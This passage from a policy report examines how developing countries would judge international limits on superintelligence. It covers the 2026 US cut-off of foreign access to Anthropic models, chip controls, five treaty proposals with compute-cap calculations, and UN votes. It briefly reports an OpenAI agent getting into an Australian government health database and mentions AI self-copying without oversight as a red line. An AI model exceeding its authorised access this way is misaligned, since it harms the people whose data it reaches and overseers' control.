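The Indian government's known response was restrained. It asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend ways to become more self-reliant, according to an Economic Times report cited in Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. An unnamed senior official told Business Standard that India would also raise the issue of access through diplomatic channels.

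Business leaders disagreed about what India should build. Pratyush Kumar, head of Sarvam AI, said more countries and companies needed to own "their own destinies", according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026). Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wanted Indian organisations to use smaller Indian and Chinese open-source models, but did not want the government to spend tens of billions of dollars matching the largest ones.

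Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of TCS, have argued that India would gain more from practical applications than from competing to build the largest models, Outlook Business reported. Companies on both sides of this debate have commercial interests, since Sarvam sells Indian models and TCS had just agreed to build products on Claude.

The cut-off weakened the case for building applications in one way, because an application stops working if somebody withdraws the model it depends on. But the alternative costs as much as before. Experts told Financial Express that catching up in computing power would take tens of billions of dollars, many times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. A cheaper compromise would be to build applications that can switch between models and to keep a downloaded open-weight model as a backup. The Mint article recommends something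 close to this, with India ensuring that foreign decisions cannot disrupt AI in health, education, government or defence, but not trying to match the frontier.

### Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia

Official reactions from these regions are hard to find. In Africa, most of the recorded responses came from journalists, entrepreneurs and policy researchers. *When the plug gets pulled*, by Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, notes that African governments learned of the order from the news, like everyone else. She acknowledges that few institutions depended on the two models, so the immediate damage was small.

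The entrepreneur Dewald van Staden, whose South African start-up ran 275 software agents, did notice. He had spent the Friday setting up new agents on Fable 5, and on Sunday he found that they had all stopped, according to TechCentral's *The US just showed it can switch off our AI*. He compared the order to rich countries' hoarding of Covid-19 vaccines. The comparison overstates the loss, because he could still use Anthropic's older models, while most Africans had no vaccine at first.

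Abdillahi warns that local data centres would not have solved the problem. American export controls generally apply to the technology and the company, so an order could also cover an American model running on servers in Nairobi. She recommends that African governments negotiate access together through the African Union, because new infrastructure would take years. She cites the American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s, when European countries acted as a bloc and won easier terms before others did. But the African Union still lacked a common position on AI two months before the cut-off, and it has much less to bargain with than Europe did.

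TechCentral also predicted that the United States would drive the Global South towards China. So far, South Africa and Kenya, two of the continent's main technology economies, have not committed to either side. Both signed the WAICO agreement in July, but China had proposed that organisation a year before the cut-off. In August South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the country would align with neither Washington nor Beijing (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side*). In September Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic itself on responsible AI and research (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*).

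Before the cut-off, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya had said in draft AI policies that dependence on American technology companies threatened security and sovereignty, according to iAfrica's *Africa's Four Biggest Tech Economies Admit Heavy Dependence on US Big Tech*.

In Brazil, Teixeira's *O interruptor da Inteligência Artificial* (2026) pointed out that debates about regulation had assumed each state would control AI within its own borders, but that an American administrative decision had now affected users everywhere. Teixeira noted that some of the sharpest criticism came from American allies, including French President Emmanuel Macron, who called the order "strictly nationalist".

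The Jakarta Post published a wire report on the order, but Southeast Asian governments seem to have said little about it publicly. American chip controls affected some of them more directly that November.

### Chip controls before and after

The United States had tried a more systematic restriction before. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May, two days before companies had to comply. The Deccan Herald article wrongly dates the rule's announcement to May.

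The rule divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, none of them in Africa or Latin America, could buy advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most of the world, including India, Brazil and most of Africa, was in the middle tier, where each country had a cap on how many chips it could buy.

The cap was 790 million units of processing performance for 2025 to 2027. An Nvidia H100 counts as nearly 16,000 units, so a middle-tier country could import about 50,000 of them over three years. If India had imported its present public pool of 45,000 chips under the rule, and all of them were H100s, it would have used 90% of its cap, leaving about 5,000 chips for everyone else in the country.

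Under the rule, orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count toward a country's cap, and approved data-centre companies could import more. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap to 100,000 chips, but that would still have been only a sixth of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

| | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Chip licences, November 2026 |
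| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it restricted | Advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models | Any use of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Advanced chips |
| Who it affected | Most countries, in tiers | All foreign nationals | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil |
| Treatment of allies | 18 had few limits | Same as rivals | Singapore and Thailand needed licences despite close ties |
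| Outcome | Rescinded before companies had to comply | Lifted after 18 days | Announced on 16 November |

The June order went further than the 2025 Diffusion Rule, which did not stop people abroad from using American models over the internet. But it also treated foreign countries more equally, putting Germany and Japan in the same position as Kenya and China. A middle-tier government could object that the 2025 rule ranked countries, but its complaint about the June order has to be that the United States put all foreigners below Americans.

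The November controls make it harder for some countries to depend less on American companies. American companies are exempt if they report their shipments, while other cloud companies need a licence for new advanced chips, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*. An adviser quoted there expects delays for sovereign AI projects and others who want to own their chips, but less trouble for firms that rent from an American cloud provider. A Malaysian ministry that wants protection from another cut-off would therefore find it easier to rent from American companies than to buy its own chips, even though Washington can order those companies to stop serving it.

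### An export order is not an agreed restriction

In the June order, one government decided who could use two finished models. The order did not limit what Anthropic or any other American company could build, and its terms allowed American users to keep using the models. No other government had agreed to it or could check the reasons for it. An international agreement to restrict superintelligence would have to limit the states that wrote it, and its members would know the terms in advance. The episode is therefore good evidence about American export policy but little evidence of how such an agreement would work.

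The cut-off is somewhat more useful as evidence about enforcement. One letter took a frontier model offline worldwide in an evening, which supports the argument that developers' home governments matter most. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Fable 5 had something like a chokepoint, because it ran on servers that Anthropic could stop using. The same letter would not have worked on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The cut-off also did not test whether a government could stop a company from secretly training a new model.

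## What would a restriction on superintelligence ask of countries that are not building it?

Under the most detailed proposal, every country would stop training AI models above a fairly low limit, open its larger chip clusters to foreign inspectors and give up some research. The limit is low enough to affect India's national models, which are far from superintelligence. Other proposals would require much less of countries without frontier developers. None of the five main proposals guarantees those countries a set amount of money or computing power.

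### Five proposals

Researchers were already drafting treaties of this kind in 2023. That year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The five proposals compared here date from 2025 and 2026, and only one includes treaty text.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, rely on deterrence instead of a treaty. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that races for AI dominance, first with cyberattacks and possibly, eventually, with strikes on data centres. They also want governments to track advanced chips and keep them away from terrorists and rogue states. Developing countries would encounter this tracking mainly when they buy chips.

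Maria Ressa, who later became a co-chair of the UN scientific panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories, including more than 200 prominent figures, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Their examples include copying itself without human oversight and controlling nuclear weapons, but they left the final list to governments.

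A month later the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, is positive about AI tools that help solve pressing problems. Requiring public support could give people in Nigeria or Bolivia a say, but the Statement does not define whose public counts or how to measure its support.

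The treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to agree to it yet, and they treat their numbers as best guesses.

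The mildest of the five comes from the head of a frontier company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, but explicitly not to halt. In the first stage, outside evaluators would get the kind of access that employees have. In the second, frontier companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. India, Brazil and Kenya are democracies but have no frontier companies, so no company of theirs would take part in the second stage.

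| | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Red Lines call | Statement on Superintelligence | Scher and colleagues | Amodei |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who negotiates | Nobody has to; rival powers deter each other | Governments | Not specified | The United States and China first, then others | Companies in democracies, then governments |
| Who is bound | Any state that makes a bid for AI dominance | Governments that agree | Presumably every developer | All members; non-members face chip denial and possibly force | Frontier companies |
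| What it limits | Projects that threaten rivals, without a number | Particular uses and behaviours | Developing superintelligence | Size of training runs, unmonitored clusters, some research | Pace of progress, without a number |
| Who inspects | Mainly intelligence agencies | Left to governments | Not specified | A technical body, plus American and Chinese teams | Outside evaluators inside companies |
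| What non-builders give up | Buying advanced chips without tracking | The option of crossing the lines | The option of building superintelligence | Larger national models, private clusters, some research | Little directly; new models arrive later |
| What they get | Less risk, if deterrence works | Less risk and a part in the talks | Less risk | Less risk, tracked chips, continued use of existing AI | Less risk |
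| Who decides when it ends | Each rival power | Governments | Nobody named | The United States and China | Not specified |

Amodei's plan could still affect latecomers. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants measures against unauthorised distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a more capable one without permission. His concern is China, but distillation is one of the cheaper ways for a small national project to improve its models.

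### Who would run the draft agreement

Unlike the nuclear treaty India rejected, the draft would prohibit every country from building superintelligence, and its training limits would apply to the United States and China as well as to Zambia. Countries would still have an unequal say in decisions.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The Council would appoint the head of the technical body, set its budget and approve surprise inspections. Treaty amendments would take effect for all parties as soon as the Council's members agreed. Other states could recommend changes, join discussions if invited, and attend a review conference every three years. The Council could expand, most likely to include states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", but few developing countries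 have either.

Scher and colleagues justify the small Council on grounds of speed and power, and compare it with the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, which oversees nuclear safeguards and has 35 members, including many developing countries. They also model their surprise inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose executive council has 41 members and reserves seats for each region. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, but the draft requires the Council's consensus. If Kenya reported a suspicious American data centre, the United States could therefore block the inspection.

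Members would have 120 days to find every cluster above the size limit, register it and bring it under monitoring. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Each would need an agency to keep in touch with AI researchers and penalise prohibited work. The Council's members would fund the technical body's regular budget, which would help poorer states, but the draft does not offer to fund the national agencies. The African Union already complains that few African officials can follow technical discussions of AI.

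The research ban would cover better ways of training general-purpose models and the design of more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal, and the draft encourages it. Most developing countries would lose little research at first, but India, which has many chip designers, would lose more, as would any country that hopes to make up for a shortage of chips with cleverer methods.

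Staying out would have serious consequences. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, and would need authorisation to sell them other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced processes. Read literally, this rule covers the processors in most phones and laptops. Scher and colleagues also mention, as a further option, cutting off non-members' access to rented chips and to AI models over the internet. If a state appeared to be working towards superintelligence, members could sabotage or bomb its hardware as a last resort.

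A country that withdrew from the agreement would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. The same rule would apply to the United States, but nobody could easily collect its chips if it refused.

### Would the cap bind a national project?

By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) would need this much computation with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens:

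6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 operations

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, so this model would be six times over the limit. It would still be far from the frontier. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 500 times the limit. The leading American companies rarely publish such figures, so estimates for newer models are less certain.

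By the same rule, the Indian model EKA-1 took at most 1.2 × 10^24 operations to train, which is just over the limit. The figure is a maximum because some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. Sarvam AI's largest model has 105 billion parameters. It would reach the limit after training on about 1.6 trillion tokens if it used all of its parameters for each token, or about 16 trillion if it used a tenth of them.

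| Training run or threshold | Operations | Compared with the draft's ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring begins under the draft | 10^22 | 1/100 |
| Ban begins under the draft | 10^24 | 1 |
| EKA-1, at most | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 |
| Dense model in the worked example | 6 × 10^24 | 6 |
| Extra duties under the EU's AI Act | 10^25 | 10 |
| Grok 4, estimated | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

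The cap could therefore stop India from training another model like EKA-1, although the frontier run in the table used more than 400 times as much computation. Scher and colleagues set the cap slightly below models near the state of the art in August 2025, because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous. They allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A public-service model in Indian languages might qualify, but either the United States or China could veto it.

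Smaller models would need permission too. If a Kenyan ministry wanted to train a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, the run would take 4.2 × 10^22 operations, which is above the monitoring threshold. The ministry would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to its training code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. These requirements could defeat much of the purpose for a government that wants its own model partly to keep sensitive data at home.

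Adapting an existing model would be much easier. The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of models that existed before the agreement. For a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model, that allows training on about 240 billion tokens, the first 24 billion without permission. That is probably more text than most African languages have online, so a university in Nairobi could continue training an existing model on Swahili text.

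Existing models would also make the starting point unequal. American and Chinese companies could keep running models trained far above the cap, while India could not train a new one to match them. Scher and colleagues count the loss of America's technological lead among the agreement's drawbacks. The United States would stop extending its lead, but its companies would keep the best closed models from before the halt. An Indian negotiator might well compare this with a nuclear treaty that recognised states as nuclear powers only if they had tested a weapon by the cutoff date.

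The cluster rule would apply more widely than the training cap. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need to be in a monitored facility. Three standard servers with eight H100s each in the same building would exceed the limit, so the rule could affect a well-equipped university.

India's public pool of more than 45,000 processors is about 2,800 times the cluster limit if they are all as powerful as H100s, though the pool is spread across suppliers. At 40% of peak speed, the whole pool could complete a training run at the draft's cap in about 16 hours. In 2025 the African company Cassava Technologies announced plans to install 3,000 Nvidia processors in South Africa. On the same assumptions, they would be nearly 190 times the cluster limit and could reach the training cap in ten days.

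Large data centres could stay where they are, keep their owners and continue running approved models. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. If inspectors could not verify what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off. The draft also mentions chips that the Council could disable remotely. It would be hard to persuade countries to accept these after the American order of June 2026, although under the draft Washington would need Beijing's agreement to disable them.

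These terms may already be too lenient. In 2025 Scher and colleagues focused on training because existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much on their own. They warned that if models that could do so arrived, an agreement would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. Amodei now believes that AI's growing ability to build its successors is the main reason progress has sped up since about the summer of 2026. If he is right, a treaty negotiated today might also have to restrict the use of some existing models, which would directly affect even countries with no AI developers.

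### Why include countries with few chips?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused and nobody else did, the next closest developer would probably reach their level within a couple of years. A halt by those two countries alone would therefore provide some time for safety research, but not the decades that Scher and colleagues think it may need.

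Their other reason is that training methods improve. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that took 5 × 10^26 operations to reach would take 10^24 in a little under six years. A cluster the size of Cassava's could then do in ten days what only a few companies can do now. A single discovery can also speed up progress. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

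This is a good argument for including every country eventually, but it does not show that the cap has to be 10^24 from the start. If the research ban worked, methods would improve slowly and governments could allow a higher cap. If it failed, they would have to keep lowering the cap anyway. The case for a low cap is that governments might not know whether the ban was working, since a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on new methods in secret.

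A restriction that included every country would also burden some more than others. Chad has no AI chips from the major cloud companies and would give up almost nothing in the near term. India, Brazil and South Africa would give up more, because they have or are building clusters that could reach the cap. Companies trying to escape the rules would look for such clusters, so the restriction would be weakened most if these countries stayed out.

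### Ways to make the terms fairer

Changing who decides would reduce safety the least. Governments could add regional seats to the Council without giving each one a veto, or let a majority order an inspection even if the state being inspected objects. The United States and China might refuse the second change, but it would make cheating by either of them harder to hide.

A small council can act quickly, which is a reason to let it tighten the rules in an emergency. Lifting them is less urgent, because a few months' delay in allowing superintelligence would do little harm. Governments could therefore require a vote of all members, or of the UN General Assembly, before the ban ended. The vote would also provide a procedure for applying the Statement's condition of public consent.

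Another option is the principle of differentiated responsibilities, which civil-society networks asked for before the Geneva meeting. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals applied this principle successfully. Most developing countries got ten extra years to phase out the main chemicals, and a fund paid for by richer countries covered agreed costs. Members also restricted trade with non-members, much as the draft would do with chips, but they combined the threat of restrictions with financial help for poor countries.

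The fund would work better for AI than the extra time would. A small country that kept using the chemicals for a decade added a little to a global problem, whereas a single superintelligence built under an exemption could be a catastrophe. A limited exemption would be less dangerous. If India could train models with up to 10^25 operations, using approved methods in a monitored centre, it would probably get models like those people can already download. But foreign companies might move their work to exempt countries, and each large cluster would shorten the time a government needed to break the agreement.

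One way to share benefits would be to provide computing power for running approved models. A halt would free up capacity on many training chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, one per cent of the computing power the five American developers were using at the end of 2025 would equal about 61,000 H100s, more than India's public pool. The draft would normally allow chip sales to members, but it does not oblige anyone to give them chips or sell them at a discount. Its promise to preserve access to AI's benefits is in the preamble, where it creates no specific duty.

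*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a ban on extreme-risk AI and an international laboratory for joint research. Under the proposal, a core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, but it should eventually apply to every country. The laboratory could let scientists from developing countries take part in the research and give their governments a claim to the results. However, states outside the core group would again be accepting rules that others had written.

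*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, instead calls for a UN-centred system that is inclusive but also authoritative and efficient. Those aims are hard to combine because inspectors need quick decisions and secret intelligence, which 193 governments would handle badly. The UN would be better suited to approving the overall terms, managing a fund and deciding when the ban should end.

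The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, tries to avoid most of these disputes by asking for less. It launched *The Essential Convergence* (2026) in Geneva on 6 July, the day the Global Dialogue opened. The report proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control. Countries would keep their own regulations but agree on definitions, minimum safeguards and joint responses. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), the think tank sees the approaches of countries including India, Brazil and South Africa as increasingly complementary.

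At the launch, the group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, suggested a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 operations for identifying high-risk models. EKA-1 falls below that range by a factor of at least 80, and no published Indian model would reach it. Companies could still train models above the threshold, because crossing it would trigger an evaluation rather than a ban. Waslekar's claim that all countries prefer evaluation before deployment is too strong, since India's guidelines begin with voluntary measures and assign regulation to existing bodies.

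The report's most distinctive idea is that countries which buy AI can restrain it. ICT4Peace describes proposals to use government purchasing, market size and minerals to bargain for fair deals and keep dangerous models out. India could try this on its own because it is the second-largest market for Claude, while a much smaller market like Lesotho would have to bargain as part of a group. The Democratic Republic of the Congo produces most of the world's cobalt, but most of that goes into batteries, so threatening to withhold it would put only indirect pressure on AI companies. Buyers could make a company test its products before selling them abroad, but they could not stop it from training a more dangerous model for its own use.

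## How would these governments read such a restriction?

Most of these governments would probably judge a restriction by who had to stop first and who had written the terms. Their votes and speeches suggest they would support a ban that bound the United States and China, but would see a slowdown designed to protect the American lead as another way of keeping them behind. India and China would be harder to persuade, because both have AI projects to lose. Few of these governments have said anything directly about superintelligence, so any account of how they would react is an inference.

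### Votes on weapons

The UN General Assembly's yearly vote on lethal autonomous weapons is the closest thing to a vote on restricting advanced AI. These weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets without a person making the decision. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) was the first resolution on the subject.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | India | China | African states against or abstaining |
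| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Against | Abstained | Mali against; Madagascar, Niger and South Sudan abstained |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained | Abstained | None |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Summary gives totals only | Summary gives totals only | Summary gives totals only |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | Not reported | Not against | Not against | None against |

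Human Rights Watch published the names for 2023 (Human Rights Watch, 2024) and again after the 2024 vote. For 2025, the summary of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) has no names. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five opponents in October 2026 as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. That vote was probably in the Assembly's disarmament committee, which usually votes some weeks before the full Assembly, so its total is not strictly comparable with the others. In 2025 the committee's total was 156 and the full Assembly's was 164.

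Nearly all African states supported the resolution by 2024. The record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows that nine states did not vote. Even if all nine were African, at least 45 of the 54 African states voted in favour. Mali had voted against the resolution with Russia a year earlier, possibly because its military government then relied on Russian fighters.

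India has moved from opposing the resolution to abstaining, and by October 2026 it was at least not voting against it. In an undated explanation of its votes on parts of the text, the Permanent Mission of India to the UN objected to a second set of talks alongside those in Geneva, and wanted governments to agree on definitions first. The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so India can block any decision there. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, names India with Israel, Russia and the United States as countries that have repeatedly used this rule to stop negotiations from starting.

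It happened again in November 2026, when Brazil, Mexico, Panama and four richer countries proposed negotiations on a set of rules and around 100 countries supported regulation, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed regulation. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the meeting ended with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, which may or may not be binding.

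These votes committed the supporters to very little. In the 2024 resolution governments agreed only to hold informal consultations, and in 2025 they asked the Geneva talks to finish a draft "with a view to future negotiation". African governments have also been more willing to vote for the resolutions than to lead on them. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists 31 co-sponsors of the 2025 resolution, of which 12 were from Latin America and the Caribbean but only two, Cabo Verde and Sierra Leone, were from Africa. Most European governments also vote for the resolutions, so support is not limited to developing countries.

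The treaty banning nuclear weapons was a bigger commitment. A UN conference adopted it in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. South Africa, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico were among the governments that had pushed for it. India and China stayed away, as did every other nuclear-armed state. The treaty has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, so it has not removed any warheads.

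China also voted against a milder text in October 2026. According to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), 150 countries supported a Japanese resolution urging the nuclear powers to carry out their disarmament obligations, and China was one of seven that opposed it. China's poor relations with Japan may have contributed to its vote.

Fewer governments support a text on AI when it concerns the strongest states' most important weapons. In December 2025, according to the United Nations, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, but one on AI in nuclear command got 118 votes, with 9 against and 44 abstentions. A ban on superintelligence would probably divide governments in a similar way if the leading states came to see it as a military asset.

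### What governments told the Security Council

China has made much the same complaint since the Security Council first discussed AI in July 2023. At that meeting its ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of trying to create "exclusive clubs", according to the South China Morning Post's *China hits out at ‘a certain country’*. In December 2024 his successor, Fu Cong, told the Council that AI was not a cake for a small group of people and that a few countries should not decide how the world governs it (Zhang, 2024, *AI is not a cake for a small group of people*, in the state-owned China Daily). Both ambassadors objected to barriers and closed groups, and neither complaint rules out a limit that applied to everyone.

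American officials have been just as consistent. In September 2025 the American representative told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI. Michael Kratsios of the White House used nearly the same words in New Delhi five months later, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Developing countries therefore know that any UN rule they praise is unlikely to bind the main developers soon, so they risk little by praising it.

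The September 2025 debate gives the best record of African concerns before the calls for a slowdown began. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned the Council that humans could lose control of AI. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* summarises how ministers replied:

- Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism".
- Algeria's foreign minister said Africa had 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and refused to let the continent become a "lab rat".
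- Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted global rules to limit the harm from a few countries and companies "wielding such immense power".
- Panama's foreign minister called urgently for an international framework covering how developers build AI as well as how people use it.

None of the developing-country speakers in that summary mentions superintelligence, though Britain's deputy prime minister told the Council it was "on the horizon" (Lammy, in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*). Sierra Leone's request still comes close to an argument for restricting superintelligence, because if its builders controlled it, they would have far more power than they have now.

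### September 2026

A year later, according to the Center on International Cooperation, speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five statements four years earlier. This figure measures attention, so a single mention of AI in a list of opportunities counts as much as a call for a treaty.

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. At the meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to work together to manage the technology. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

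Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the meeting that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", or simply receive standards they had little part in shaping, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). In the same report, Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, said that AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services if it was well governed. That condition means a government with no AI industry was asking for rules as well as access.

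Pakistan gave the most direct answer to the proposals for slowing down. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Council that his government took them seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, collected this and other statements from the week, and the differences between them are large:

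| Government | What its representative said | What it suggests about a restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barbados | AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" | Open to limits, but not to terms written by others |
| South Africa | Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules, and in processing its own minerals | Support would depend on having a part in the talks |
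| Türkiye | Wants a UN convention on AI | Open to binding rules |
| India | Each nation has a right to develop its own models | Likely to oppose a low limit on training |
| Nigeria | "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" | Sceptical of rules based on extreme risk |
| Argentina | Will not regulate before harm occurs | Likely to oppose nearly any version |

The right-hand column is inference. Nigeria's vice-president, who delivered his country's statement, also said that people could use AI "to wage war", and Nigeria was an early supporter of the nuclear ban. His government could dislike talk of catastrophe and still vote for a limit that mainly affected American and Chinese companies.

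Finland and Norway launched a separate call for independent pre-release tests of frontier models, common standards, and work towards a possible international institution. By Norway's count, 22 leaders supported it at the launch, or about one in nine UN members. Because the appeal was new, governments that didn't sign at once may still be considering it.

António Guterres tried to connect the safety agenda with the access agenda. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* reports that he asked for "responsible pacing" of AI development and a risk-management framework with independent oversight, and wanted developing countries to share in the benefits. President Trump told the same UN General Assembly that people were exaggerating the dangers of AI, as he thinks they do with climate change, and he has called the risks a "hoax".

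### BRICS and the US–China dialogue

The BRICS governments met in New Delhi in September 2026, and their declaration came out at about the same time as Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace. The Irish Times contrasts a West that fears extinction with developing countries that want access. The declaration supports part of that contrast. The leaders did not mention slowing down. They called AI an "immense opportunity" for growth, asked for wider access to AI resources, and put "mitigating potential risks" at the end of a list of aims that begins with energy efficiency.

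The declaration cannot be a reply to Amodei, because negotiators would have settled most of the text before he published anything. The eleven members include India, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all of which have national AI projects, so the declaration is better evidence of what ambitious middle-sized and large states could agree on than of what Malawi or Bolivia would accept.

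South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, replied to Amodei at the summit. He supported the call for outside checks and government oversight of AI companies, said that people should "neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly", and listed medicine, education and farming among the fields that AI could transform. So one of the leading African governments has accepted part of a frontier company's safety proposal, but there is no sign that Ramaphosa's support covered the part of Amodei's essay about protecting the lead of the United States and its allies.

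Later that month the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Axios reported that the American side called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump had just argued at the UN for calling AI in general "superintelligence", so the American name makes the talks sound more ambitious than they are. The Center on International Cooperation calls the agreement a narrow deal on incidents.

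Even so, it is the only official process in which the two countries that could stop most frontier development are discussing AI with each other, and China is the only developing country in it. If it ever produced a restriction, the governments of other developing countries would probably see the text only after it was finished.

### Four versions of a restriction

A government's reaction would depend heavily on the restriction's design. The table gives the most likely reading of four versions. Every entry is an inference, since no government has taken a position on any of these versions in full.

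| Version | African Union members | India | China | Small states without an AI industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A universal ban that binds the leaders first | Fair, if it leaves room for African projects | Fair in principle, but not with a low cap on training | Acceptable if the United States stops at the same time | Fair |
| A US–China deal offered to others | Imposed, though many would sign | A new nuclear club | A success for its diplomacy | Imposed, but worth signing for benefits |
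| A slowdown that protects the American lead | Gatekeeping, with some useful checks on companies | Unfair, unless India is on the protected side | Containment | Gatekeeping |
| Denial of models and chips while leading laboratories continue | Exclusion | Proof that it must build its own | Proof of what it has been saying | Exclusion, with little immediate effect |

A universal ban that began with the leaders would suit most African governments, judging by their near-unanimous vote on autonomous weapons in 2024, their support for the nuclear ban and Sierra Leone's 2025 speech. Nigeria's 2026 statement is the main evidence against this. Support would probably weaken if the ban came with limits as low as those Scher and colleagues drafted, because clusters like the one planned in South Africa would then need foreign inspectors. The African Union has asked for control over its own computing and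 would find it hard to give that up in the same treaty.

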